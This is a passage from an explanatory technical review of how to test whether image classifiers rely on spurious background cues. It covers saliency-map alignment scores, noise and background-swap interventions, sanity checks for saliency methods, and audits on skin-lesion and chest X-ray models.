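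The count could also be too low, since workers saw only five of the 2,048 features per class. In the 2021 study, spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so the sixth and seventh would probably have added more. All the features also come from one adversarially trained network. The 2022 paper reports that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, so an ordinary network may rely less on some of these cues, and may use others that this one doesn't. The labels are best used as a list of possible cues to test on the model being deployed.

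### Testing whether the model needs the region

A saliency map can't show whether a model relies on a suspected cue. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in 2022, maps highlighted a hospital tag even for models that didn't use it. Finding information about the cue inside the network doesn't show that the model relies on it either. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the internal features of their hair-colour networks. It reached an AUC of 0.982 for a heavily biased network and 0.972 for one trained on nearly balanced data, although the biased network did far worse on the rare combinations of gender and hair colour.

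An intervention test gives more direct evidence because the developer changes the image and observes what happens to the output. Singla and Feizi add random noise to the masked region:

edited image = original image + σ × noise × mask

The mask has values between 0 and 1, so the noise is strongest where the feature responds most and fades elsewhere. The noise has a σ of 0.25, which leaves the content recognisable to a person. If accuracy falls much more when the noise is on the water than when it is on the bird, the model depends more on the water.

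An ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 95.4% on the class "drake", the male duck. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. With 65 images per feature, those drops amount to at least 27 extra mistakes for a spurious region and at most three for a core region.

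The result is strong evidence that the network uses the water, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the duck. The researchers corrupted one feature at a time, so when they added noise to the head, the rest of the bird and the water were intact. The feature is also most prominent in the 65 images, so the drop is probably larger than it would be for a random photo of a drake.

Drake was an extreme case, but other classes showed a similar pattern. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Singla and Feizi illustrate 15 of these classes, and the network was more than 95% accurate on 11 of them.

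A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one. Suppose a model answers "drake" if it detects either water or a green head. Adding noise to only one of them doesn't change the answer, because the other is enough. The test shows whether the model needs the region to classify these images. To find out whether the cue alone can produce the answer, the developer has to add it to images of other classes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags, or put the object in front of the wrong background.

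### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photos and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background came from another photo of the same class in one version, and from a photo of a random class in another. Comparing these two versions is more informative than comparing either with the original photos, because both have unnatural edges where the object meets the background. A difference in accuracy between them must therefore come mainly from whether the background fits the object.

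Waterbirds works in the same way. In a 2026 study, Achara and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images, 98% of which had a matching background. The test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the best and worst combinations differed by 24 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and by 42 for a vision transformer. With balanced training data, the differences were 3 and 6 points, so the networks trained on the unbalanced data relied heavily on the background.

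The researchers then covered an eighth of each image, using their shortcut-group maps to choose which cells to cover. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in accuracy and in the gap between the best and worst combinations.

| Cells covered | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: gap | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the background | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
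| Linked to the bird | −26.5 | +58.8 | −18.5 | +40.3 |
| Random | −8.7 | +35.1 | −2.6 | +12.3 |

The swapped backgrounds show that the background matters, though a developer who saw only the first row might conclude that it hardly does. The first row probably shows little effect because covering an eighth of the image leaves plenty of forest or water. Removing only part of a widespread cue can't show that a model ignores it, so this kind of test is better suited to a tag or a watermark than to scenery.

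Editing the network's internal values instead of the pixels gave clearer results. Achara and colleagues reduced the values in regions linked to the background and increased those in regions linked to the bird. This narrowed the gap by 5.4 points for the ResNet-50 and 9.7 for the transformer, and raised accuracy by 3.7 points for both. Edits based on randomly shuffled background maps widened the gap slightly for the ResNet-50 and by 7.1 points for the transformer, so the location of the edits seems to matter. But because the successful edit changed both regions, the improvement may come as much from increasing the bird values as from reducing the background values.

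The 2025 study had tried a similar correction on hair colour. It raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour from 20.8% to 74.8%, while maps with shuffled values left accuracy at about 21%. On chest X-rays, where the cue seemed to be spread over much of the image, the same correction made little difference.

### How the edit can distort the result

An edited image is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. If accuracy falls after someone blacks out the water, the cause may be the missing water or the black patch. Singla and Feizi chose noise rather than black patches because ordinary ImageNet models haven't learned from images with black regions. The 2026 study includes the same warning about its own masking tests and describes them as inconclusive. With a finer grid, random masking sometimes did more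 damage than masking the chosen regions.

Black patches can also reveal the shape of the object they cover. If a developer blacks out a duck exactly along its outline, the model can still use that outline to classify the image. A rectangle hides the outline, but it also covers some of the water.

Noise has the opposite problem, since it leaves much of the cue visible. A model that tolerates noise well may show almost no drop whichever region is corrupted, so the useful comparison is between regions in the same model. But a large region receives more noise in total than a small one. Singla and Feizi repeated their comparison with similar total amounts of noise and found similar trends, so the size of the water region is unlikely to explain the drake result.

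The noise level also matters. The same ResNet-50 identified every clean image of triumphal arches and ostriches. When the researchers raised σ to 2.0 on the spurious regions, accuracy was still about 40% for arches but nearly zero for ostriches. Noise that strong is extreme, so the developer should test several levels and give most weight to those at which people can still recognise the image.

Most of these distortions affect any edit of the same kind, so a control edit can reveal them. The developer can apply the same noise or patch to an equally large region that shouldn't matter, ideally at a similar distance from the object. If noise on the water causes a 40-point drop and noise on an equal area of sky causes a 2-point drop, the larger drop isn't due to noise in general. For a swapped background, the control is another background of the usual kind, pasted in the same way.

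## Does a higher score mean a more reliable model?

Deploying the candidate model with the highest explanation alignment makes sense only if models with higher scores are also more reliable. Bang and colleagues looked into this with their 195 ImageNet classifiers, which they took ready-made from the public library TIMM. The models had between 1 and 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. The researchers used the bounding boxes that come with ImageNet's validation images as the human masks.

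Scores were much lower with Vanilla Gradients than with Grad-CAM. The best average overlap with Vanilla Gradients was 0.2, which isn't far above chance. If a box covers 40% of an image and 15% of the pixels are salient, randomly scattered salient pixels would have an overlap of about 0.12, and the highest possible overlap is 0.375.

Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, at least partly because their gradient maps are blocky. The choice between overlap and pointing hits mattered much less.

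Some very accurate models had low alignment, as you would expect if they used background cues that also occur in the validation images. Other models had high alignment but low accuracy. Bang and colleagues suggest that these may rely on a spurious cue inside the object, such as the colour red for apples. A simpler possibility is that a weak model uses the right part of the photo but still confuses similar breeds of dog.

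### Why didn't alignment predict transfer?

The researchers also tested whether more aligned models adapt better to a new task. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photos in 100 categories. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression to the values the network computes just before its final layer, using one labeled photo per category. They expected the more aligned models to do better, but found no correlation between alignment and performance.

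Bang and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that explanation alignment shows how a model behaves on the images tested but doesn't predict how well it generalises. The other is that alignment does matter for generalising, but not for photos as simple as these, which usually contain a single object and little background that could mislead a model.

Another weakness of the transfer test is that it replaces the final layer, while a saliency map explains the output of the whole ImageNet classifier. Suppose a network computes one value for wolves and another for snow, and its final layer gives snow a large weight in the score for "wolf". The maps will highlight snow and alignment will be low. Replacing the final layer removes that weight but keeps the value for wolves, so the network may still transfer well.

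A better test would leave the original classifiers unchanged and show them objects against the wrong backgrounds, as in the 2020 study *Noise or Signal*. If the more aligned models lost less accuracy than others with a similar design and similar original accuracy, the second explanation would be right and CIFAR-100 was too easy. If they lost just as much, alignment would have failed to predict generalisation in a case where it should.

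In the digit experiment by the same team, the model with the low score generalised badly when the colours of the squares became random. But the experiment compared only one pair of models and used an extremely strong cue, so it provides little evidence about smaller differences in score.

Results for other kinds of alignment are also mixed. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reviews work on models whose measures of image similarity match people's judgments. This alignment has improved transfer in some studies, but the benefit depends on the task, as it helps with image retrieval and may make classification worse.

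### How a spurious cue can hide inside the object

Overlap and pointing hits measure only location, so a model that identifies apples by colour alone can get a perfect score on a dataset where every apple is red and then fail on green ones.

Texture is a more common example. Shape and texture are both on the object, so a human mask can't show which one a model relies on. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested networks on an existing set of images that combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. People classify about 96% of such images by shape. The best networks in the study did so about 70% of the time, well above an ordinary ResNet-50.

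Finding such a cue requires changing the object itself. A developer could recolour the apples and see whether the predictions change. This test is worth running even when the alignment score is high, because the cue would not lower the score.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A low score can result from a flaw in the saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests to find saliency methods whose maps don't depend on what the model has learned. In the parameter randomisation test, they replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. If a map depends on what the model has learned, it should change a great deal.

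In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes whenever the weights do. A method whose output stays the same when the weights change can't be explaining them.

The label randomisation test compared maps from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The second network can't have learned what a real "3" looks like, because its labels had nothing to do with the images.

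Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop's maps with Grad-CAM's. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, but whether they marked a pixel as counting for or against the prediction had become essentially random.

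The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. An unfaithful map can therefore also make a score too high. If a photo shows a sharp object in front of a blurred background, a method that mostly traces edges will highlight the object even if the model relies on the background. A developer can check for this by computing explanation alignment for a copy of the network with random weights. If that copy scores about as well as the trained network, the score depends mostly on the photos.

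Passing the tests doesn't show that a map is right, because a map could change completely when the model's weights change and still highlight the wrong part of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the tests as a necessary condition for any explanation method.

Failing the sanity checks is less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. In an ordinary photo with one prominent object, maps from a trained network and a random network may both highlight that object. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both Vanilla Gradients and Guided Backprop passed. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from a random network's maps. This version of the test is more relevant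 to background cues because it checks whether the map can separate the object from something beside it.

Researchers still use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to programs that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the layer-by-layer version to check the maps from its own transformer.

Other ways of judging saliency methods can favor a different one. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) had 166 people use LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop maps to estimate an image classifier's accuracy. Guided Backprop did best on the mathematical measures, which included how well the maps matched boxes around the objects. But Grad-CAM helped people most, and their trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods. So a good match with the boxes is a poor reason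 to choose a saliency method.

Even Vanilla Gradients, which passed the 2018 tests, produced false alarms in the 2022 experiments with planted hospital tags. *Feature salience* (2026), which studied watermarks and lightness, argues that explanations reflect how prominent a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. This might explain such false alarms.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a check that doesn't use saliency maps. It uses small pictures of clothing with one of three planted cues: a coloured patch, a photographic background or a colour cast. Each model gets two edited versions of a picture. One keeps the garment and replaces everything else with the dataset's average background, and the other keeps only the cue. When the cue is a photographic background, the researchers fill in the area where the garment was so that the model can't identify the garment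 from its outline.

A developer can make the garment-only version with just the human masks they already have for the comparison. If a model has a low alignment score but is just as accurate on objects without their background, it doesn't need the background for those images, and the low score may come from an inaccurate map. The background could still mislead the model in other images, so the developer should also test the background alone.

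### Traffic signs and useful backgrounds

Even if the map is faithful and the model does rely on the background, this need not be a fault. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a healthy classifier relies on the object and a faulty one on the background.

A computer graphics program generated six datasets of German traffic signs. Each had 82 kinds of sign, with 500 training and 600 test images per kind. In three of the datasets, each sign appeared where German traffic rules make it most likely, so signs warning about wild animals had natural backgrounds and signs warning about children had urban ones. In the other three, the backgrounds were random. Within each group of three, the datasets differed only in how much the camera angle varied.

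The researchers trained three convolutional networks on each dataset: a ResNet-50 and two sizes of a newer design called ConvNeXt. They computed Grad-CAM maps and Kernel SHAP maps. Kernel SHAP resembles LIME in that it removes random groups of patches and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The score was the share of positive saliency that fell on the sign, measured on 16,400 test images with matching backgrounds. These are the results for the datasets with a fixed frontal camera:

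| Network | Kernel SHAP: trained on random backgrounds | Kernel SHAP: trained on matching backgrounds | Grad-CAM: trained on random backgrounds | Grad-CAM: trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Across all camera settings, networks trained on matching backgrounds had less saliency on the sign in 15 of 18 comparisons, so the score usually fell, as it should, when the background became informative. But the differences were small, at most 0.026 with Kernel SHAP and 0.128 with Grad-CAM, and those between network designs were often larger. No single cutoff would separate the networks trained on matching backgrounds from the others. With Kernel SHAP, for example, the ResNet-50 that could have learned a background cue scored 0.731, while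 the ConvNeXt-Small that had no such cue to learn scored 0.659.

The saliency methods also give conflicting results on network size. Sielemann and colleagues write that larger networks focused more on the background. The Grad-CAM results support this, but with Kernel SHAP, the larger ConvNeXt had more saliency on the sign than the smaller one for every dataset.

Another experiment suggests a harmless reason for saliency outside the object. When the researchers trained networks on signs of a single shape, such as only triangles, the share of saliency on the sign rose by 0.03 to 0.08. They think that a network trained on all the shapes uses the border between sign and background to recognise the shape. That is plausible, but the networks trained on one shape had only 25 kinds of sign to tell apart instead of 82, and the easier task may explain part of the rise.

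The paper's main argument is that background attention can be useful. Networks trained on matching backgrounds were consistently more accurate on test images with matching backgrounds (p = 0.0001), but the gain was never more than 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of the 49,200 test images. The significance test counted two stages of each training run as separate results, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

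This gain doesn't show that using the background is desirable, since a model could also gain accuracy by using the snow behind wolves. In the same table of accuracies, training on matching backgrounds raised accuracy by about 0.02 points on test images with matching backgrounds and lowered it by about 0.04 points on those with random backgrounds, averaged over the networks, camera settings and training stages. Both differences are very small because the signs were easy to recognise and because knowing only that a background is "urban" or "natural" isn't enough to identify one of 82 signs. We can't tell from this experiment how the score would behave if the background cue were strong enough to replace the sign.

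Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background attention isn't inherently harmful, and that developers should find out why it occurs and decide whether it is desirable in the intended setting. Low saliency on the object is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to tell whether the model is faulty. The study supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim that the extra background attention is beneficial.

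### Do more accurate models agree less with people?

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks with click maps, which record the parts of a photo that people selected as important for recognising the object. They measured the rank correlation between each network's gradient maps and the corresponding click maps, then divided it by 0.66, the typical correlation between maps from two halves of the human participants. A score of 100% therefore means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

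The highest agreement was only 38%, for DenseNet121. Among networks more accurate than this one, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, had 22% agreement, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Agreement therefore does not fall steadily with accuracy across the full range of networks.

As a baseline for these percentages, the researchers averaged all the click maps into one, which was brightest near the centre, and compared it with the click map of each photo. Although this average map was the same for every photo, it matched people's clicks at least as well as the gradient maps from 42 of the 84 networks did.

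Part of the pattern may come from the maps, because the comparison included transformers, whose gradient maps look different from those of convolutional networks. But ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Fel and colleagues also compared people and networks without using saliency maps for the networks. They showed 199 people photos that revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. They tested the networks on the same images and compared how quickly accuracy improved as more pixels were visible. Here too, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less like people, so flaws in gradient maps are less likely to explain the whole result.

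*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison using models from the TIMM library and smoothed gradients. Agreement with the click maps rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50, then fell sharply among more accurate models. This supports the earlier finding, but it isn't an independent replication, because Linsley and Serre also worked on the 2022 study and both studies used the same kind of human data.

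Lower agreement doesn't necessarily make the accurate models less reliable. Fel and colleagues consider two explanations equally likely. The networks may have become better than people at the task by using features people don't use, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. Linsley and colleagues show examples of a transformer relying on watermarks and backgrounds, but we can't tell from examples how much of the decline is due to such cues.

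The answer also depends on what kind of agreement researchers measure. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well networks' internal features predicted the choices people made while learning a task. Predictions tended to be better for larger models (correlation of 0.48) and for models trained on more images (0.52). As models become more capable, they can thus get better at predicting people's choices while their gradient maps become less like people's click maps.

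Training can improve both accuracy and agreement. Fel and colleagues penalized differences between a network's gradient map and the click map during training. This raised a transformer's agreement from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. The transformer also became more like people in the animal experiment, which the penalty didn't directly target, so the training seems to have changed more than the maps. But after such training, a high score on the click maps partly reflects the training itself, so it is weaker evidence that the model is free of spurious cues.

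### Which comparisons between models are fair?

A comparison is fair if the models differ only in what the developer wants to test. Chang Ortega and colleagues, for example, trained 11 versions of a network with the same design, size and data, varying only the training goal. The goal ranged from only predicting labels to only modelling what the images look like. Agreement with click maps was highest for a mixture that gave image modelling a weight of 0.3, and lower at both extremes. Because everything else stayed the same, the training goal is a credible explanation for the difference.

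| Comparison | Is it fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same network, trained with and without a suspected cue | Yes, with several copies of each | The training data are the main difference |
| An old and a new version of one model | Yes, if the design is unchanged | Random differences between training runs still matter |
| A transformer and a convolutional network, scored with Vanilla Gradients | No | The maps have different shapes for reasons unrelated to the cue |
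| One model scored with Grad-CAM and another with Vanilla Gradients | No | The scores have different ranges |
| An ordinary model and one trained to match human masks | No | The second model was trained to raise the score |

Every comparison should also use the same images, human masks and threshold, and the same rule for choosing which class to explain.

Several copies are necessary because training is partly random, as the three smile classifiers showed. A developer who trains one model before removing a cue and one after could easily mistake a random difference for an improvement. With five copies of each, the developer can see whether the two groups of scores overlap.

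An intervention test is a better way to choose between candidate models with different designs. A 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy when the background changes means the same for a transformer as for a convolutional network, and the test doesn't use a saliency map.

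## What has the comparison shown on medical images?

Most of the experiments so far used everyday photos or cues that researchers had planted. Medical images are a harder test because their cues come from how hospitals take and process images, only specialists can draw good masks, and even specialists may not know everything in an image that helps with a diagnosis.

### A dermatologist and a melanoma classifier

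Boggust and colleagues tried Shared Interest with a dermatologist who wanted to know whether to trust a model that classifies photos of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The photos came from the public ISIC 2016 Challenge dataset, which includes an outline of every lesion, and the researchers used these outlines as the human masks. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.822 on the validation set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, so a model that called every lesion benign would get 0.5, however rare melanoma was in the data.

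For each photo, the researchers computed a LIME map for the predicted class and kept the five patches that most supported the prediction. They then sorted the photos into their eight patterns and spent 30 minutes reviewing examples of each with the dermatologist.

The dermatologist's first impression of the model was good. After seeing malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly, with a salient region that closely matched the lesion's outline, the dermatologist said that "obviously it does a pretty good job." Photos in which the model had used only part of the lesion caused some concern, especially when the unused part contained signs of cancer.

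The dermatologist then saw photos in which the salient region was mostly outside the lesion, either on skin further away or on artefacts. The artefacts occur only in the dataset's benign images, so a model can label any image in this dataset that contains one as benign without error. In a clinic, the same artefact could appear next to a melanoma, and the model might then miss the cancer. The dermatologist could accept a few such photos, but concluded "I would discard the model" because there were too many.

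The dermatologist found it interesting when the model used the skin around the lesion as well as the lesion itself, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented area. The dermatologist wondered whether the model was detecting changes too subtle for people to see. That is only a hypothesis, and the model could just as well have been using the lighting. But a score based only on the lesion's outline penalises nearby skin and artefacts equally, so a second mask that includes a margin of skin would be useful.

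Keeping five patches per photo may also have made the model look worse than it was. If LIME's segmentation turns a small lesion into a single patch, up to four of the five salient patches have to be on the surrounding skin, even if the lesion mattered far more than those patches combined. This could explain some of the photos with salient skin, but probably not those with salient artefacts.

The case shows that an expert with no training in machine learning can use a set of scores to reach a clear decision in half an hour. But it involved only one expert and one model, which the researchers had trained for just four passes through the data. A hospital that had already paid for a model might be more reluctant to discard it. Boggust and colleagues think the dermatologist might have missed the problem if they had looked at random photos instead. That is plausible, but testing it would require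 a comparison group of dermatologists who browse without the scores. The decision also depended on LIME being right about the artefacts, which an intervention test could check.

### How well do saliency maps find disease on a chest X-ray?

In October 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta published a benchmark that compares saliency maps with radiologists. They wanted to measure how reliably and accurately seven widely used saliency methods identify abnormalities, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

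The benchmark uses 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined every abnormality, or "finding", and these outlines are the human masks. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The team scored this second group against the first group's outlines too, which gives a measure of how well radiologists do on the same test.

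The team trained networks to recognise ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Grad-CAM with the convolutional network DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its overlap was 24% lower. These maps were averaged over many versions of the network, and usually matched the outlines better than maps from a single network did.

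The gap was largest for small findings and for those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 66% lower than the radiologists'. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this. If the grid has 14 by 14 cells and the X-ray shows an area about 40 cm wide, each cell is about 3 cm wide, as big as the largest spot radiologists call a nodule.

Even the radiologists' best average overlap with the reference outlines was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. On two hazy findings with no sharp border, the saliency maps had a higher overlap than the radiologists did. An overlap of 0.60 on an X-ray can therefore be a good result.

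The network recognised medical devices, such as tubes, almost perfectly (AUC 0.969), but the most salient pixel was on the device in only about 36% of cases. The network may have used something that tends to accompany tubes, such as the way technicians X-ray very sick patients in bed. Or it may have used the tubes themselves, and the saliency map was too coarse to show a thin line.

The score alone can't settle this, because it depends on both the model and the map:

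| | The map is faithful | The map is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the finding | High score | Usually a low score, and a false alarm |
| The model uses something else | Low score, as intended | Usually a low score, but for the wrong reason |

Saporta's team makes essentially this argument and concludes that nobody should rely on saliency maps to judge which parts of an image a model uses. Ridley also reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team considers the maps not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

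The conclusion about evaluating models seems stronger than the evidence. Poor localisation makes a low score ambiguous, but differences between scores can still be informative. Suppose the same network and saliency method give a hit rate for collapsed lungs of 0.50 when a chest drain is visible and 0.10 when it isn't. The coarse grid affects both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the developer should investigate. But the benchmark does rule out a fixed cutoff, such as "reject any model with a hit rate below 0.50", because it would reject models just because the findings they detect are small.

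An intervention test could help settle whether the network used the devices. If erasing the tube from the X-ray lowers the predicted probability, the network was probably using the tube and the map was misleading.

Another approach is to build a network that is easier to explain. *MedicalPatchNet* proposes one for chest X-rays and uses the 2022 outlines to compare its maps with those of an ordinary network. Developers can take this approach while they are still choosing a design, but not when they have to audit a finished model.

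### When the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong

The 2022 benchmark measured whether maps point to disease. Hospital staff who check a model before using it may also take a well-placed map as a sign that the diagnosis is correct. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, designed an audit to test that assumption.

The researchers used 15,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public dataset in which several radiologists independently drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding. They kept only the boxes on which at least two of three readers agreed. They audited DenseNet-121, a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXtV2-Tiny), and a transformer (Swin-B), which they adapted to X-rays with LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights. They computed 1,528 saliency maps with Integrated Gradients and measured, among other things, the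 share of total saliency inside the boxes.

Even when the models were right, the share of attribution inside the box averaged at most 0.153. Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels and tends to scatter small values over the whole image. When the box is small, the values outside it add up, so this result doesn't show that 85% of each decision came from the background. If a box fills 5% of the X-ray, a share of 0.153 is about three times the level expected by chance.

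The audit therefore also compared saliency with chance in cases where the patient had an abnormality but the model named the wrong one. Overall, saliency inside the boxes was 9.8% higher than chance would predict (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). The excess is modest, but luck is a very unlikely explanation for it. The maps highlighted real abnormalities alongside incorrect labels, so someone who checked only whether the map highlighted the disease could have approved a mistake.

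The same thing happened with findings the models missed. Zain and colleagues call a miss "attentive" if the map highlights the finding and "blind" if it doesn't. Of the transformer's misses, 51.4% were attentive, including every enlarged heart it missed.

A model that confuses two lung diseases while using the diseased part of the lung has a real problem, but not one caused by a background cue such as a hospital tag. The result is therefore evidence against using overlap to measure correctness, but much weaker evidence about whether overlap can reveal a background cue.

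The audit also included the weight-randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which DenseNet-121 narrowly failed. The correlation between its maps before and after randomisation was 0.512, against 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for the transformer. Much of what DenseNet-121's maps show therefore seems to come from the X-ray rather than from what the network has learned, so its overlap scores deserve less trust than the other two models'.

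The researchers explained only the finding that the model ranked highest for each chest X-ray. An X-ray can show several findings at once, and some rarely rank highest, so the comparison excluded pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and two other clinically important findings. The omission of pneumothorax is particularly serious because doctors often treat it with a chest drain, and a model could learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition. A developer who repeats the audit can avoid this gap by computing a map for every finding that the model reports.

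Zain and colleagues describe the result as a warning signal and recommend using the audit alongside ordinary error analysis. They note that the result comes from a single dataset with coarse boxes, and that they haven't tested it at another hospital or on new patients.

### Can maps flag a model's mistakes at a new hospital?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a test of this kind across three sites. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counts as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per model.

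A hospital has no radiologist's outline of the disease for new patients, because a radiologist who had drawn one wouldn't need the model's answer. The researchers therefore used a much broader mask. A program located the lungs and heart on each X-ray and drew a slightly enlarged region around them. This region contained nearly everything radiologists had marked in the three datasets.

They scored each map by what they call anatomical enrichment:

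enrichment = (share of the saliency inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region fills)

If the region fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the saliency, enrichment is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. Evenly spread saliency gives an enrichment of 1. Enrichment is saliency coverage weighted by pixel scores and divided by the coverage expected by chance, so scores are comparable between hospitals that frame the chest differently.

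The researchers also repeated the comparison with the 2022 radiologists, on 520 findings from the Stanford X-rays. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with a hit rate of 88.8% for the radiologists. DenseNet-121's hit rate was about 35% lower than the radiologists', close to the 2022 result. It varied by finding, from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH to 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

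Part of the gap comes from findings that the model missed. DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 54.1% over all 827 outlined findings at Stanford and 68.7% over those it had reported. The transformer's hit rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1% when only its reported findings were counted. Grad-CAM seems to work poorly on this transformer, so the researchers relied mainly on LIME and SHAP for it.

The main test concerned "flags", the cases in which a model reports that a finding is present. Many flags were wrong, so there was plenty for a warning system to catch. Chapagai and colleagues measured each possible warning signal by an AUC, here the probability that a random correct flag scores higher than a random wrong one. They compared enrichment with the model's own confidence, meaning how far its output was from the threshold for reporting a finding. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

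| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUC of confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| AUC of enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change in AUC when enrichment is added | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

For the last row, the researchers built an error detector from the model's confidence and how much its answer changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted versions with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied them unchanged everywhere else. Adding enrichment made almost no difference at the NIH and made the detector worse in Hanoi. For the transformer, enrichment alone had an AUC between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the detector changed the AUC by less than 0.005. After accounting for statistical uncertainty, the researchers rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

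Confidence wasn't a great signal either, but it was useful. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi, the share that were wrong fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment instead lowered that share only to 50.3%, and at the NIH it raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### Why didn't the location of the evidence help?

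For DenseNet-121, Chapagai and colleagues point to a simple identity. The score for a finding, z, is a weighted sum of the averages of the network's last feature maps, plus a constant b. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, its map is the same weighted sum, computed separately in each cell (up to a constant factor). Adding up the map M over all N cells therefore gives back the score:

sum of M over all cells = N × (z − b)

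The grid here has 10 by 10 cells, so if z − b is 2, the map's values add up to 200, whether the evidence is on a tumour, a harmless shadow or a tag in the corner. The map shows where in the image the evidence behind the score is, but it can't be used to independently check how strong that evidence is.

Enrichment could still have helped by showing where the evidence is. It was nearly unrelated to confidence among the flags, so it added separate information, but it had little to do with whether a flag was right. Confident false alarms, like correct diagnoses, usually come from something in the chest that resembles disease. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags had enrichment below 1.

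The change in Hanoi is more surprising. At the NIH, after adjusting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were more likely to accompany correct flags. Results with LIME and SHAP changed in the same direction, so the cause isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

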